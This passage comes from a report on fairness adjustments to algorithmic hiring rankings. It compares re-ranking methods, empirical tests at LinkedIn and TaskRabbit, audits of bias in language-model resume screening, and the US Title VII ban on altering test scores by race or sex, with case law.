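An employer that guesses applicants' groups from names or other details can undo the whole adjustment with two mistakes. If its software takes A.84 for a member of group B and B.79 for a member of group A, DetGreedy fills group B's second place with A.84, and the top five are the same people as before the adjustment. The employer's report nevertheless shows two of every five people in group B, as required.

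Awasthi and colleagues studied a milder version of the problem, in which the group data contain errors when the employer sets the rule but are correct when it applies the rule to new people. They proved that adjusting for equalized odds will not widen the gaps between groups under two conditions. First, the rates at which the data misidentify members of each group must add up to no more than 100%, which is true of nearly any guess better than a coin toss. Second, among equally qualified people of the same group, errors about group must be unrelated to the software's decision.

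The second condition is harder to meet in hiring. Awasthi and colleagues give an example that satisfies it, in which the employer guesses sex from height and predicts aptitude from university grades. But an employer usually has only the resume for both purposes. If a mention of a women's chess club both reveals an applicant's sex and lowers her score, the software will mark down the same women it correctly identifies as women. Even a moderate violation of the condition can make the adjusted decisions more biased than the original ones.

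### Recruiters who stop reading early

Lists with the same members can still give them very different chances. He and colleagues describe a measure called group exposure, the share of recruiters' total attention that goes to one group. A common assumption, which Nandy and colleagues use in their simulations, is that the second place gets 63% as much attention as the first, the third 50%, the fourth 43% and the fifth 39%. On that assumption, the five lists compare as follows:

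| Place | Score order | Group cut-offs, equal selection rates | DetGreedy | CDF rescoring | Equal-opportunity ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A.95 | A.95 | A.95 | A.95 | A.95 |
| 2 | A.91 | A.91 | A.91 | A.91 | B.86 |
| 3 | A.88 | A.88 | B.86 | B.86 | A.91 |
| 4 | B.86 | B.86 | A.88 | A.88 | B.79 |
| 5 | A.84 | B.79 | B.79 | A.84 | A.88 |
| Attention to group B | 15% | 28% | 30% | 17% | 36% |

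Group B makes up 40% of the applicants and fills 40% of the places on three of the lists, but it gets less than 40% of the attention on every list. Of those three, group B gets the least attention with group cut-offs, because they determine who is on the list but not the order. A recruiter who stops after three names on that list sees nobody from group B. If the employer interviews all five people, the order hardly matters.

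Two of FA\*IR's designers later preferred to train the model for equal exposure instead of re-ranking its output. In *Reducing Disparate Exposure in Ranking*, Zehlike, Diehn and Castillo (2018) considered re-ranking legally vulnerable after *Ricci v. DeStefano*. They also objected that it treats the original order as the most accurate, so every change appears to reduce quality. When the original scores are biased against a group, moving its members up can make the ranking more accurate, as it did in some of their experiments.

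## Effects on accuracy and on who is hired

Re-ranking moves lower-scoring people above higher-scoring ones, so it usually lowers predicted quality. The loss depends on how well the scores predict performance and whether the labels are correct. The benefit is also uncertain, because a recruiter or manager still chooses from the adjusted list.

### The loss in predictive quality

If an employer's probabilities are accurate and it wants only to find as many qualified people as possible, it should use the same cut-off for everyone. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, proved the equivalent result for judges deciding which defendants to detain before trial. Equal detention rates or equal false positive rates require a separate cut-off for each race. Using records from Broward County, Florida, they estimated that equal detention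 rates would raise violent crime by released defendants by 9%, and that equal false positive rates would raise it by 7%.

Those percentages don't measure hiring outcomes, but the same mathematics applies to hiring. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) reviews proofs that an employer can reach either equal selection rates or TPR parity with the least loss of performance by setting a separate minimum score for each group, using the best available predictions. An employer that meets the same target another way will find the same number of qualified people or fewer. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion about decision makers who differ only in how much they value diversity. For any policy that doesn't set a separate minimum score for each group, there is another that serves some of them better and none of them worse.

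These proofs do not show whether the smallest possible loss is large. In the invented example with 1,000 applicants, TPR parity reduced the number of qualified hires by less than requiring a disparate impact ratio above 0.8 did. In Hardt and colleagues' lending data, the loss was much smaller under TPR parity than under equal approval rates. Neither comparison uses hiring records.

Personnel psychologists have studied the trade-off in hiring for decades, under the name "diversity–validity dilemma". Validity is the correlation between a test score and later job performance, from 0 for a useless test to 1 for a perfect one. If the score predicts equally well in each group, and both scores and performance are measured in standard deviations, then:

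Loss in expected performance = validity × fall in the average score of those hired

Suppose an adjustment lowers the average test score of the people hired by 0.2 standard deviations. If the test's validity, meaning its correlation with job performance, is 0.51, their expected performance falls by 0.10 standard deviations. The long-accepted validity estimate for tests of general mental ability was 0.51, but in 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues lowered it to 0.31, which makes the loss 0.06. Validity studies usually cover people who already have the job, whose scores vary less than applicants' scores, so researchers scale the correlation up. Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier reviews had scaled it up too far. Some other psychologists think the new figures are too low.

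The revision changed which tests looked best. Structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same questions and interviewers score the answers in the same way, ranked first with a validity of 0.42. They also produce a smaller gap between Black and white applicants, about 0.2 standard deviations compared with about 0.8 for mental ability tests. If scores follow a bell curve and an employer selects 20% of white applicants, a gap of 0.8 means it selects about 5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.25. With a gap of 0.2 it selects about 15%, a ratio of 0.75. In 2024 some of the same researchers found that dropping mental ability tests from a set of selection tests greatly reduced adverse impact and hardly changed how well the set predicted performance. An employer may therefore be able to narrow the gap with less loss of accuracy by changing what it measures than by re-ranking applicants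 on a poor measure.

### When the labels are wrong

All these calculations assume the recorded outcome is correct. In hiring, Fabris and colleagues consider errors that differ between groups most serious in the outcome variables. For example, women who come across as self-confident are often penalized for it, while hiring managers value the same trait in leaders.

The 1,000-applicant example shows what such errors do to the measured cost. Suppose that supervisors labelled some of group B's qualified people "unqualified", and that the labels for group A are correct. The number of qualified people on each shortlist then depends on how many of the supposedly unqualified people from group B could in fact do the job:

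| Mislabelled share of the "unqualified" people shortlisted from group B | Unadjusted | TPR parity on the recorded labels | Ratio of at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 114 | 111 | 107 |
| One in four | 115.5 | 115.5 | 113 |
| One in two | 117 | 120 | 119.5 |

If a quarter are mislabelled, the list adjusted for TPR parity contains as many qualified people as the original. If half are, both adjusted lists contain more. An employer that checked the lists against its own records would get the figures in the first row in every case and conclude that adjustment had lowered quality.

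The TPR-parity list also fails to equalize TPRs when the labels are wrong. If a quarter of the group B applicants labelled "unqualified" are really qualified, group B has 200 qualified applicants, not 100. The list contains about 41 of them, so group B's actual TPR is about 21%, against 37% for group A. Moving further towards equal selection rates would bring the actual TPRs closer together.

The loss can also become a gain when the person choosing is biased. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (Parasurama and Ipeirotis, 2025) cites a theoretical model by Kleinberg and Raghavan of the Rooney Rule, the National Football League's requirement that teams interview at least one minority candidate for head coach. In the model, the rule can increase both the number of minority hires and the quality of hires if the decision maker unknowingly underrates minority candidates. The paper also cites a model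 by Fershtman and Pavan in which a more diverse candidate pool has no effect or backfires, because employers judge minority candidates less accurately.

### LinkedIn's live test

The largest field test of re-ranking comes from LinkedIn. For three weeks in 2018, Geyik and colleagues showed a random half of several hundred thousand Recruiter users lists re-ranked by the DetGreedy algorithm, while the other half saw the original order. The re-ranking aimed to give each list the same gender mix as all the members who matched the search.

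The lists changed a great deal. The share of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%. In the original top 100, the less well represented gender had on average about 77% of its target share, and after re-ranking it had about 99%. (Geyik and colleagues report these as logarithms, −0.259 and −0.011.)

The number of messages recruiters sent to candidates and the number that received favourable replies both stayed within about 1% of their original levels, and neither difference was statistically significant. With so many users, a serious drop in the usefulness of the lists would probably have shown up.

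But Geyik and colleagues do not report messages by gender. The total could have stayed constant whether recruiters contacted more women or scrolled past them and contacted the same men as before. The test also measured nothing after the message, so it provides no evidence about interviews, hires or job performance. Since LinkedIn counts every matching member as qualified, the result supports using representative lists to source candidates, but provides little evidence about a TPR target based on job performance.

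### Choosing from a re-ranked list

Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, measured what LinkedIn did not. They took three lists of ten workers from TaskRabbit, a site where people hire help for odd jobs. Each list had seven men and three women, with most of the women in the bottom half. The researchers replaced the workers' names with common white names to keep race from affecting the results, and showed each worker's tasks completed, positive reviews and reliability.

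They then recruited 1,079 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, to act as employers. Each participant picked four workers, in order of preference, for each of three jobs: moving assistance, event staffing and shopping. Some participants saw the workers in TaskRabbit's order, some in a random order and some in a DetGreedy order, which put the women in second, fourth and sixth place. Women made up 30% of every list, so choices unrelated to gender would give them about 30% of the picks.

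| Women's share of picks | TaskRabbit's order | Random order | DetGreedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving assistance, first pick | 10.3% | 22.0% | 27.7% |
| Moving assistance, all four picks | 23.3% | 27.3% | 28.5% |
| Event staffing, first pick | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% |
| Event staffing, all four picks | 29.9% | 30.5% | 32.4% |
| Shopping, first pick | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Shopping, all four picks | 28.5% | 31.3% | 32.9% |

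Re-ranking had a large effect on the first pick but a small one on the full set of four. An employer hiring one person for moving assistance would have chosen a woman nearly three times as often, but an employer hiring four people for event staffing would have hired almost the same gender mix. Random order alone produced much of the gain, which suggests that part of DetGreedy's benefit came from undoing TaskRabbit's order rather than from any particular target.

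The workers' profiles mattered as much as the job. In one list, none of the women had completed any tasks and the men had completed at most two, so their profiles were similar. For that list, DetGreedy raised women's share of the four picks for moving assistance from 11.9% to 21.6%. In another list, the men had far more experience than the women, and the share rose only from 16.5% to 18.4%. In the third list, the women had slightly better records, and participants gave them 49.2% of the picks for event staffing before re-ranking and 46.9% after.

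Sühr and colleagues also swapped the workers' genders, so that each list had three men and seven women. DetGreedy then raised men's share of first picks from 17.3% to 25.8% for moving assistance, from 15.2% to 22.1% for event staffing and from 16.1% to 25.7% for shopping. Overall, participants picked underrepresented men less often than they had picked underrepresented women with the same records, except for moving assistance. For that job, they sometimes preferred men even when the women had more experience.

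The participants were not professional recruiters and hired nobody, and they saw all ten workers on one page. Real recruiters who stop reading early might respond more strongly to the order. The experiment also did not measure which workers would have done the job well. Its DetGreedy target was fixed at 42% women, the share in the site's whole workforce, so the results apply to representation targets and cannot show how recruiters would respond to a TPR target.

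Experiments without a ranking found similar limits. In *Hiring with Algorithmic Fairness Constraints*, an earlier version of their study, Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2023) describe an experiment by Peng and colleagues. A more balanced set of candidates corrected participants' bias in some jobs but had no effect in strongly gendered ones, such as nanny and urologist.

### When a manager chooses from the shortlist

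Even an unbiased manager can undo an adjustment. Suppose seven men and three women of similar ability apply for a job, and the software must shortlist the best man and the best woman. If the manager judges candidates exactly as the software does, she hires the best of all ten applicants. That person is a woman 30% of the time, the same as without the rule. If the manager's judgment is unrelated to the software's, the woman on the shortlist has a 50% chance of being hired. If the two judgments partly agree, her chance is between 30% and 50%. In one of Parasurama and Ipeirotis's models, it is 42% when the correlation between the judgments is 0.5.

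Parasurama and Ipeirotis simulated what would have happened at eight American technology companies if each shortlist had contained as many women as men. None of the companies required balanced shortlists. The companies' records covered 799,108 applicants for 3,608 jobs. A typical job had 233 applicants, of whom 36 passed the first screening, 7 passed the first interview and 2 received offers. For the simulation, the researchers trained one model to predict the recruiters' screening decisions and another to predict who passed the first interview.

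The 2023 version gives the results by type of job, for jobs with fewer female than male applicants:

| Type of job | Women among applicants | Women among finalists, ordinary shortlist | Women among finalists, balanced shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering and technical | 26% | 24% | 32% |
| Finance and accounting | 35% | 40% | 48% |
| Product and design | 35% | 40% | 45% |
| Sales and marketing | 35% | 45% | 48% |
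| Business development and operations | 35% | 40% | 43% |
| Legal and public relations | 27% | 49% | 51% |
| Customer service | 42% | 51% | 51% |
| Human resources | 36% | 64% | 55% |
| All jobs | 32% | 37% | 42% |

Balanced shortlists raised women's share of finalists most in finance and engineering, although women were still only a third of the engineering finalists. They made no difference in customer service. Women's share fell in human resources, but the simulation covered only 11 finalists there, so the drop was about one person.

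In the 2025 version, the estimated average correlation between the software's and managers' scores was 0.43. It was higher in finance (0.49) and engineering (0.45) than in legal and public relations jobs (0.35), probably because a resume shows technical skills more clearly. Across 254 jobs, women made up a smaller share of finalists where the two scores were more strongly correlated, though the fitted relationship levels off at a correlation of about 0.58.

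The estimates of managers' preferences are rough because the manager model, which used only the resume and the job description, was much less accurate than the screening model. Managers also learn things in interviews that neither model had as input, so their real agreement with the software is probably lower than estimated, and balanced shortlists may work somewhat better than in the simulation. But the simulation also assumes that managers would not react to the policy, and research on affirmative action has found that colleagues sometimes regard its beneficiaries as less competent.

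A balanced list can also fail to change who is hired if recruiters and managers have different incentives. Facebook once gave recruiters extra points for hiring diverse candidates, but the managers who made the final decisions had no such incentive. Many of the candidates received no offer, and recruiters went back to their usual methods.

### Comparing the targets in one simulation

A balanced shortlist is a stricter requirement than equal selection rates. If 300 men and 100 women apply for 40 interviews, equal selection rates give women 10 places and a balanced shortlist gives them 20. If the men and women have the same distribution of scores, a single cut-off produces equal selection rates without lowering quality, while a balanced shortlist has to include women who score below that cut-off. In the 2023 simulations, balanced shortlists never raised the expected quality of the person hired,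 and usually lowered it.

Parasurama and Ipeirotis also compared several targets on the same applicants, the closest thing to a direct comparison in hiring data. Requiring equal selection rates reduced the share of women hired, because the software had been selecting women at a higher rate than men. Requiring equalized odds, which includes TPR parity, changed little, because the software's error rates were already similar for men and women. In this comparison, "qualified" means only that a recruiter had shortlisted the applicant.

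The best method for increasing the share of women was a balanced shortlist of men and women whom the manager model scored as similarly as possible. It lowered expected quality only slightly, especially when neither the software nor the manager predicted performance well. But the companies had no usable performance data, so the researchers generated artificial quality scores with assumed correlations.

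The simulation did not include TPR parity on its own, and neither the LinkedIn test nor the TaskRabbit experiment set a TPR target based on performance. An employer therefore cannot learn from these studies which of the two criteria leads to better or more diverse hires after real managers make their choices.

### Which groups language models favour

Adjusting a ranking to meet either criterion raises whichever group the ranking disadvantages. Studies of language models disagree on which group that is. Employers often assume they know, partly because field experiments have found that human recruiters favour white applicants.

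In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested language models that match resumes to job descriptions, changing only the names on the resumes. The models significantly favoured names associated with white people in 85% of tests and names associated with women in 11%. In 2025 Jiafu An and colleagues asked chat models to score about 361,000 resumes for entry-level jobs. Women scored higher than men with similar qualifications, but Black men scored lower than comparable white men. These gaps would change a candidate's chance of being hired by 1 to 3 percentage points.

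Another 2025 study by Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found that realistic details, such as a company's name and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, made models favour Black over white applicants and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12%. In Castleman and colleagues' tests, described earlier, models that had to choose between equally qualified candidates picked white men least often.

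The studies used different models and tasks, and either difference could explain why their results disagree. The 2024 study matched documents by similarity, which is different from asking a chat model for a judgment. Developers also train chat models to avoid discrimination, which may lead some models to overcompensate. An employer therefore has to measure the gap in its own rankings for each type of job, rather than rely on a published audit, and measure again when it changes the model or the prompt.

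DetGreedy would correct a ranking whether it favoured women or men. But if an employer names women as the protected group in FA\*IR and the model favours women, FA\*IR leaves men's disadvantage in place.

The two criteria can also favour different groups in the same ranking. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 40 of the men and 20 of the women are qualified. A model that slightly favours women shortlists 24 qualified and 6 unqualified men, and 14 qualified and 8 unqualified women:

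| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 30% | 22% |
| True positive rate | 60% | 70% |

An employer aiming for a disparate impact ratio of four-fifths would move women up in the ranking, because the ratio is 0.73, but one aiming for TPR parity would move men up. Audits that compare only equally qualified candidates cannot reveal this conflict, because it depends on how many people in each group are qualified and how many unqualified people the model selects.

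## The United States ban on altering test results by race or sex

An employer that moves any group up its ranking, whatever the criterion, may violate Section 703(l) of Title VII. This clause, the score-alteration ban, forbids changing the results of employment tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress added it in 1991 in response to how the federal government had used one aptitude test.

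### The aptitude test behind the ban

In the late 1980s the most widely used employment test in the United States was the Department of Labor's General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB). Bent tells its history in the law review article *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020). The battery had 12 subtests of mental, perceptual and manual skills. A statistical analysis suggested that it could predict performance in all 12,000 jobs in the American economy, so the department began using it to decide which job seekers to refer to employers.

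Officials realised that ranking people by raw score would produce large racial disparities and invite disparate impact claims. They therefore converted each raw score into a percentile among test-takers of the same race, a practice called within-group norming, or race norming. A raw score of 300 might put a white candidate at the 45th percentile and a Black candidate at the 83rd. Employment offices referred people by percentile, so the Black candidate with 300 ranked level with a white candidate who had a much higher raw score. If an office referred everyone at or above the 80th percentile, it would refer about a fifth of each group, giving a disparate impact ratio close to 1.

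The National Research Council, which advises the federal government on science, reviewed the GATB in 1989. Its committee found that the test predicted job performance only modestly, and recommended that the department keep adjusting minority scores. The committee's reasoning was similar to Nancy Cole's. When a weak test gives one group lower scores on average, it screens out a larger share of that group's capable workers. The committee used this concern for qualified people, which also motivates TPR parity, to defend a method that equalised selection rates.

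In 1990 President George H. W. Bush vetoed a civil rights bill because he thought it would lead employers to hire by quota. The bill did not mention race norming, but some people believed that employers would need it to avoid liability. In 1991 Senator Alan Simpson introduced a bill against adjusting the results of "ability tests" by race or sex. The vice chair of the EEOC, R. Gaull Silberman, had criticised the GATB percentiles and the use of separate standards on the Foreign Service's written exam and on one employer's test of actual job tasks. House Democrats came to see that no civil rights bill would succeed without a ban, and language similar to Simpson's went into the compromise that became the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

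### The wording, applied to rankings

The ban is a single sentence in Title 42 of the U.S. Code. It covers "employment related tests" used in selecting or referring people for jobs or promotions. Nobody may "adjust the scores of" these tests, use "different cutoff scores" for them or "otherwise alter the results" on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The list does not include age or disability, which other statutes cover. For now, this report treats a ranking model's score as a test result.

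The words "adjust the scores of" fit CDF rescoring, which uses almost the same arithmetic as the GATB norms. The Department of Labor compared each person with all test-takers of the same race, while CDF rescoring compares each person with past qualified people of the same group. In the example with ten applicants, CDF rescoring gave A.91 and B.86 the same new score of 0.8. Averaging the old and new scores, as Nandy and colleagues allow, makes the adjustment smaller, but the adjustment still depends on group.

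Separate cut-offs for TPR parity are plainly "different cutoff scores". In the same example, cut-offs of 0.83 for group A and 0.81 for group B selected the same five people as the unadjusted ranking. The employer would still be using different cut-offs, and a later applicant who scored 0.82 would pass in group B but fail in group A.

DetGreedy is a less obvious case because it changes no scores and sets no cut-off. It only makes sure that each group fills its share of the places. The fire department in Shreveport, Louisiana, did something similar. A 1980 settlement with the federal government set the city a goal of filling at least half its firefighter vacancies with Black applicants and 15% with women. Everyone took the same exam and needed 75 to pass. The city sorted those who passed into a white male list, a Black male list and a female list, each in order of score. It advanced equal numbers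 of men from the top of the two male lists to the next stage, and usually all the women who had passed. White men whose scores were too low to advance from their list sued.

In *Dean v. City of Shreveport*, the city argued that it had one cut-off, 75, for everybody. Judge DeMoss (2006) rejected this for the Fifth Circuit because the city used the scores again when it chose who would go forward. Picking the top names from separate lists had "the practical effect of requiring different cutoff scores". He added that the ruling would stand even if the process turned out to be valid affirmative action under the Constitution.

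DetGreedy has the same effect. In the example, the lowest successful score was 0.88 in group A and 0.79 in group B, and A.84 lost a place that a shared cut-off would have given him. A court that followed DeMoss would probably find a violation. It would probably also find one with equal-opportunity ranking, which chose the same five people by a different calculation. With FA\*IR, the employer can run the statistical test without violating the ban, because the test alters nothing, but moving people up by group when a ranking fails the test is a violation.

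A random tie-break is safe under this clause because the result depends on chance, not group. If an applicant from each group scores 0.84 and one place is left, the employer can toss a coin. The *Lewis Court of Appeals opinion* (2011), from *Lewis v. City of Chicago*, describes how the city hired 11 groups of applicants between 1996 and 2001 by drawing at random from everyone who had scored 89 or more on an exam. The lawsuit was about the cut-off's disparate impact on Black applicants, not the random draw.

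The lotteries that equalized odds usually needs are different, because only one group faces them, so the cut-offs still depend on group.

### Score bands

Some employers treat close scores as ties, a practice called banding. San Francisco's police department did so after its 1989 promotion exams had an adverse impact on minority candidates, as Judge Wallace (1992), in *Officers for Justice v. Civil Service Commission*, explains. The city started from the standard error of measurement, which estimates how much a person's score would vary if they took the same exam again:

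Standard error = standard deviation of scores × √(1 − reliability)

Band width = 1.96 × standard error

Reliability runs from 0 for a test whose results are pure noise to 1 for a test without error. The formula gave a band of 4 points on the sergeants' exam, and 52 of the 747 candidates scored within it. Everyone in the band counted as equal. After the city promoted the top scorer, the band slid down to start at the next highest score.

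At first the city wanted to use race alone to choose within the band, and the trial court refused to allow it. The city then added professional conduct, education, and training and experience as criteria. The trial court accepted this version, and the Ninth Circuit upheld it.

*Officers for Justice* is weaker support for banding than it looks. The police union argued that bands broke the new ban on altering scores, but only in its reply brief, so Wallace treated the argument as waived and did not decide it. Unlike a typical private employer, the department also had an undisputed history of discrimination and an earlier settlement that called for efforts to promote minorities and women.

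The Seventh Circuit decided the question nine years later. Chicago's fire department had banded the scores on its promotion exams, so if 92 and 93 fell in one band, a Black firefighter with 92 counted as equal to a white firefighter with 93. In *Chicago Firefighters Local 2 v. City of Chicago*, Judge Posner (2001) held that banding is not in itself race norming. He compared it to a school replacing number grades with letters, which helps a student with 90 and hurts one with 89, whatever their race. But he had "no doubt" that the law would forbid bands adopted to make lower Black scores seem higher.

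Suppose the employer with ten applicants uses a band of 0.06. After it picks A.95, A.91, A.88 and B.86 in order, the band for the last place runs from 0.84 down to 0.78 and includes A.84, A.80 and B.79. Under Posner's reasoning, the employer could lawfully choose among the three by years of experience or by coin toss if it had set the width for a reason unrelated to group. If it had tried several widths and kept the one that let B.79 in, its records of this would be evidence of the forbidden purpose. San Francisco first proposed selecting by group within the band, which here would mean choosing B.79 because she belongs to group B. Reject-option classification also selects by group near a cut-off.

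The statistical case for bands is also weaker for software. A conventional model gives the same resume the same score every time, so it has no retest error, though its prediction may be badly wrong. An employer would have to base the band on prediction errors instead, which it can measure only with records of job performance. A language model whose score changes from one run to the next is more like San Francisco's exam in this respect.

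### Changing the test for everyone

Nassau County, New York, tried to reduce the racial gap by changing its police entrance exam. About 25,000 people applied, and the county counted only nine of the exam's 25 sections, according to *Reverse discrimination* (2010), an article on public employment law. William Hayden and 67 other white, Latino and female applicants sued. They claimed that an exam designed to reduce the impact on minority candidates necessarily discriminated against everyone else.

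Judge Keith wrote the Second Circuit's opinion. The county had designed the exam with race in mind, but it gave everyone the same test, scored all the answers the same way, and set no separate cut-offs. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Hayden v. County of Nassau* records that the trial court dismissed the case before trial in March 1998 and the Second Circuit affirmed in June 1999.

A ruling from San Francisco points the other way. Before the city adopted bands, it changed the weights of the parts of a promotion exam to reduce the adverse impact. The new weights applied to every candidate, but in 1988, before the score-alteration ban existed, the Ninth Circuit held that reweighting to reach a particular result was unlawful discrimination. Counting nine sections out of 25 is also a choice of weights, so the rulings are hard to reconcile. The safest reading is that an employer may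 design a test to have less impact on a group but should settle the scoring before it knows who will benefit.

### Is a resume-ranking model an "employment related test"?

The score-alteration ban applies to rankings only if they are "employment related tests", and Bent argues that they aren't. Congress left that term undefined, but it used the wider term "employment practice" elsewhere in the same section, including in the rules on disparate impact. In the Americans with Disabilities Act, Congress listed "employment tests or other selection criteria". The Uniform Guidelines also cover tests "and other selection procedures". If every selection procedure were a test, the extra words would be unnecessary.

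Bent also relies on the 1991 congressional debates, which were about ability tests such as the GATB. He finds no sign that Congress meant to stop an employer with a valid affirmative action plan from adjusting anything else in an application. His example is an employer that interviews white applicants with a high school grade average of at least 3.0 and minority applicants with at least 2.75. Bent considers neither the grade average nor a model that predicts success from such records to be a test. Scherer and colleagues similarly note that regulators wrote the existing rules for exams that people take, while algorithmic tools mostly use a candidate's history.

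The same history can also support a broader reading of the ban. Title VII already contained the phrase "professionally developed ability test", and Simpson's bill used "ability tests", but Congress enacted the broader phrase "employment related tests". Silberman also complained about a test that sampled the actual job, which suggests that the concern went beyond general aptitude.

Like the GATB, a resume model gives each applicant a number that is supposed to predict performance, and somebody refers the applicants with the highest numbers. A grade average is different because a school produces it for its own purposes. Bent's reading would also create a loophole. An employer could feed exam answers into a model, adjust the model's output by race, and say that it had not altered any test results.

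Whether the ban applies may therefore depend on the tool. Software that scores answers to set questions is hard to distinguish from an exam. If a ranking combines a coding test with resume data, adjusting the combined score changes how much the coding test counts, and an employer would struggle to argue that it had not altered the test results. Bent's argument is strongest for a model that uses only resumes, but it still depends on the meaning of a word that Congress did not define. An employer that relies on it will learn whether it was right only after someone sues.

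### Equal accuracy as a reason for adjusting

An employer may want to adjust scores because they are less accurate for one group, without seeking any particular number of hires. Bent gives the example of an imaginary city that promotes firefighters by a written test and a field test, each worth half the mark. The city finds that the written test predicts success well for white candidates but not for others, and that the field test does the reverse. It therefore wants to count the written test for 75% for white candidates and 25% for nonwhite ones. With invented marks for two candidates, the result would be:

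| | Written mark | Field mark | Equal weights | Weights for white candidates | Weights for nonwhite candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 90 | 70 | 80 | 85 | 75 |
| Candidate 2 | 70 | 90 | 80 | 75 | 85 |

The new weights would improve the predictions for both groups. But with the same answers, Candidate 1 would get 85 if white and 75 if Black. Bent concludes that the city would violate Title VII even though its reason is legitimate.

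There is a reasonable case for treating adjustments that equalize accuracy differently from score norming. Bent quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork, who imagines a minority whose clever students go into mathematics and a majority whose clever students go into finance. A formula that ignores group will learn to favor finance, because the majority is larger, and will overlook the minority's best students. A formula that uses group to interpret a student's field correctly gives nobody a bonus. Bent thinks Congress was targeting a cruder practice, norming total scores on tests that everyone assumed were neutral.

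Courts have also accepted different standards for men and women on physical tests. *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016) concerned a fitness test that required 30 push-ups of men and 14 of women. The Fourth Circuit ruled that an employer may set different fitness standards for the sexes if they are equally burdensome. It sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether these standards met that condition.

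But *Bauer* depends on physical differences between the sexes, and it would be difficult to extend to race or to the resumes of claims handlers. The score-alteration ban has no exception for changes made for a good reason. Chicago had not relied on the accuracy argument, but Posner considered it and wrote that a city could not add ten points to each Black candidate's score, even if it believed that Black candidates with lower scores did the job just as well. Bent does not claim that the aim makes an adjustment to a test legal, either. He defends group-aware models by arguing that they aren't tests.

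The accuracy argument is also a weak justification for TPR parity. It applies when the same score means different things in the two groups, for example if applicants from group B who score 0.79 do as well in the job as applicants from group A who score 0.85. In that case, the remedy is to correct the scores. When the scores are already calibrated, TPR parity can still require separate cut-offs, and an employer that sets them can't claim that it is only interpreting the evidence correctly.

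Under this clause, the choice between TPR parity and a disparate impact ratio probably makes no difference, because either way the employer would be changing results according to group. The purpose matters more when the method ignores group, as with Posner's bands. Such a method can be unlawful if it is meant to raise one group's scores. Under the rulings so far, however, adjusting results by race is unlawful even when the purpose is equal accuracy.

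### The general ban on disparate treatment

Even if a court agrees that an employer's software is not a test, the employer must still comply with the rest of Title VII. The law forbids refusing to hire someone because of race, color, religion, sex, or national origin, and forbids classifying applicants on those grounds in ways that deprive them of opportunities. Employment agencies also may not refer people for jobs on those grounds, which could matter to a company that ranks candidates for other employers. Since 1991, a plaintiff has generally needed to show only that race or sex was a motivating factor in a decision, even if other factors played a part.

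A.84 could easily show this. DetGreedy placed B.79 ahead of him because group B was below its minimum, and the software's log would record that reason. The employer could not claim business necessity, because Congress ruled out that defence for intentional discrimination. It also could not argue that Title VII required it to correct an imbalance in its workforce, because the statute does not require preferences for that purpose.

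It matters whether the software is a test because the general ban leaves room for some affirmative action plans. Wallace held that the 1991 Act did not change the earlier case law on such plans, because Congress had included a provision protecting affirmative action "in accordance with the law". An employer with a valid plan might therefore defend a group-aware ranking under the general ban, but under DeMoss's ruling the plan would be no defence to a claim that the employer had altered test results. The employer Bent describes, which has two grade thresholds, needs such a plan. Without one, asking white applicants for 3.0 and minority applicants for 2.75 would be disparate treatment, whether or not a grade average is a test.

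## Arguments that group-aware adjustment is lawful, and the replies

An employer can make three arguments for a group-aware ranking: that the adjustment is not discrimination, that it is voluntary affirmative action, or that it was necessary to avoid liability for disparate impact. With any of them, the employer must address *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had acted on the racial pattern in its test results.

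The fire department in New Haven, Connecticut, chose lieutenants and captains using written and oral exams, for which candidates studied for months. The firm that wrote the exams oversampled minority firefighters when it analysed the jobs, and it put two minority assessors on every three-person oral panel. But the ten candidates eligible for eight lieutenant posts were all white, and of the nine eligible for seven captain posts, seven were white and two were Hispanic. The city feared a lawsuit. Its civil service board split two to two, so the results never took effect, and several firefighters who had passed sued for disparate treatment.

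In Ricci v. DeStefano, the trial court reasoned that wanting to avoid a racially skewed result is not an intent to discriminate, and the appeals court agreed. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that New Haven had thrown out its firefighter promotion exam results because the high scorers were white, and that good intentions did not excuse this. The city needed a "strong basis in evidence" that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact, which it lacked.

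Bent thinks a court would treat ranking software the same way, because an employer that tells a program to pick good workers subject to a race-aware constraint has made a human decision to use race. It wouldn't help the employer that the program also weighs experience and skills.

### Correcting a biased score

In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), Pauline Kim, a law professor who studied the four-fifths rule with Raghavan, argues that a court should first ask whether the employer has discriminated at all, a step this reasoning skips. An employer that hasn't discriminated owes no justification, but one that begins by pleading affirmative action has conceded that it discriminated and must meet a demanding standard.

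Her case rests on causation. A plaintiff must show that he lost something because of race or sex, and an employer can think about either without causing such a loss. In *Duffy v. Wolle*, an employer advertised a job nationally to attract a diverse pool and then hired a woman. The Eighth Circuit rejected a male rival's claim because no evidence suggested that the employer had chosen on any basis other than qualifications, and because having to face more competitors is not a legal injury.

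Kim adds that hiring software rarely has one correct ranking to compare with. Developers choose the label, the data and the type of model, and models that perform equally well disagree about individuals. She cites Emily Black and Matt Fredrickson, who found that removing a single person from the training data changed other people's results surprisingly often. A rejected applicant therefore can't easily prove that he would have succeeded if the developer had ignored race. He also had no right to benefit from a bias. If supervisors rated Black employees below equally productive colleagues, a developer who drops those ratings lowers some white applicants' chances, but only by taking away an unfair advantage.

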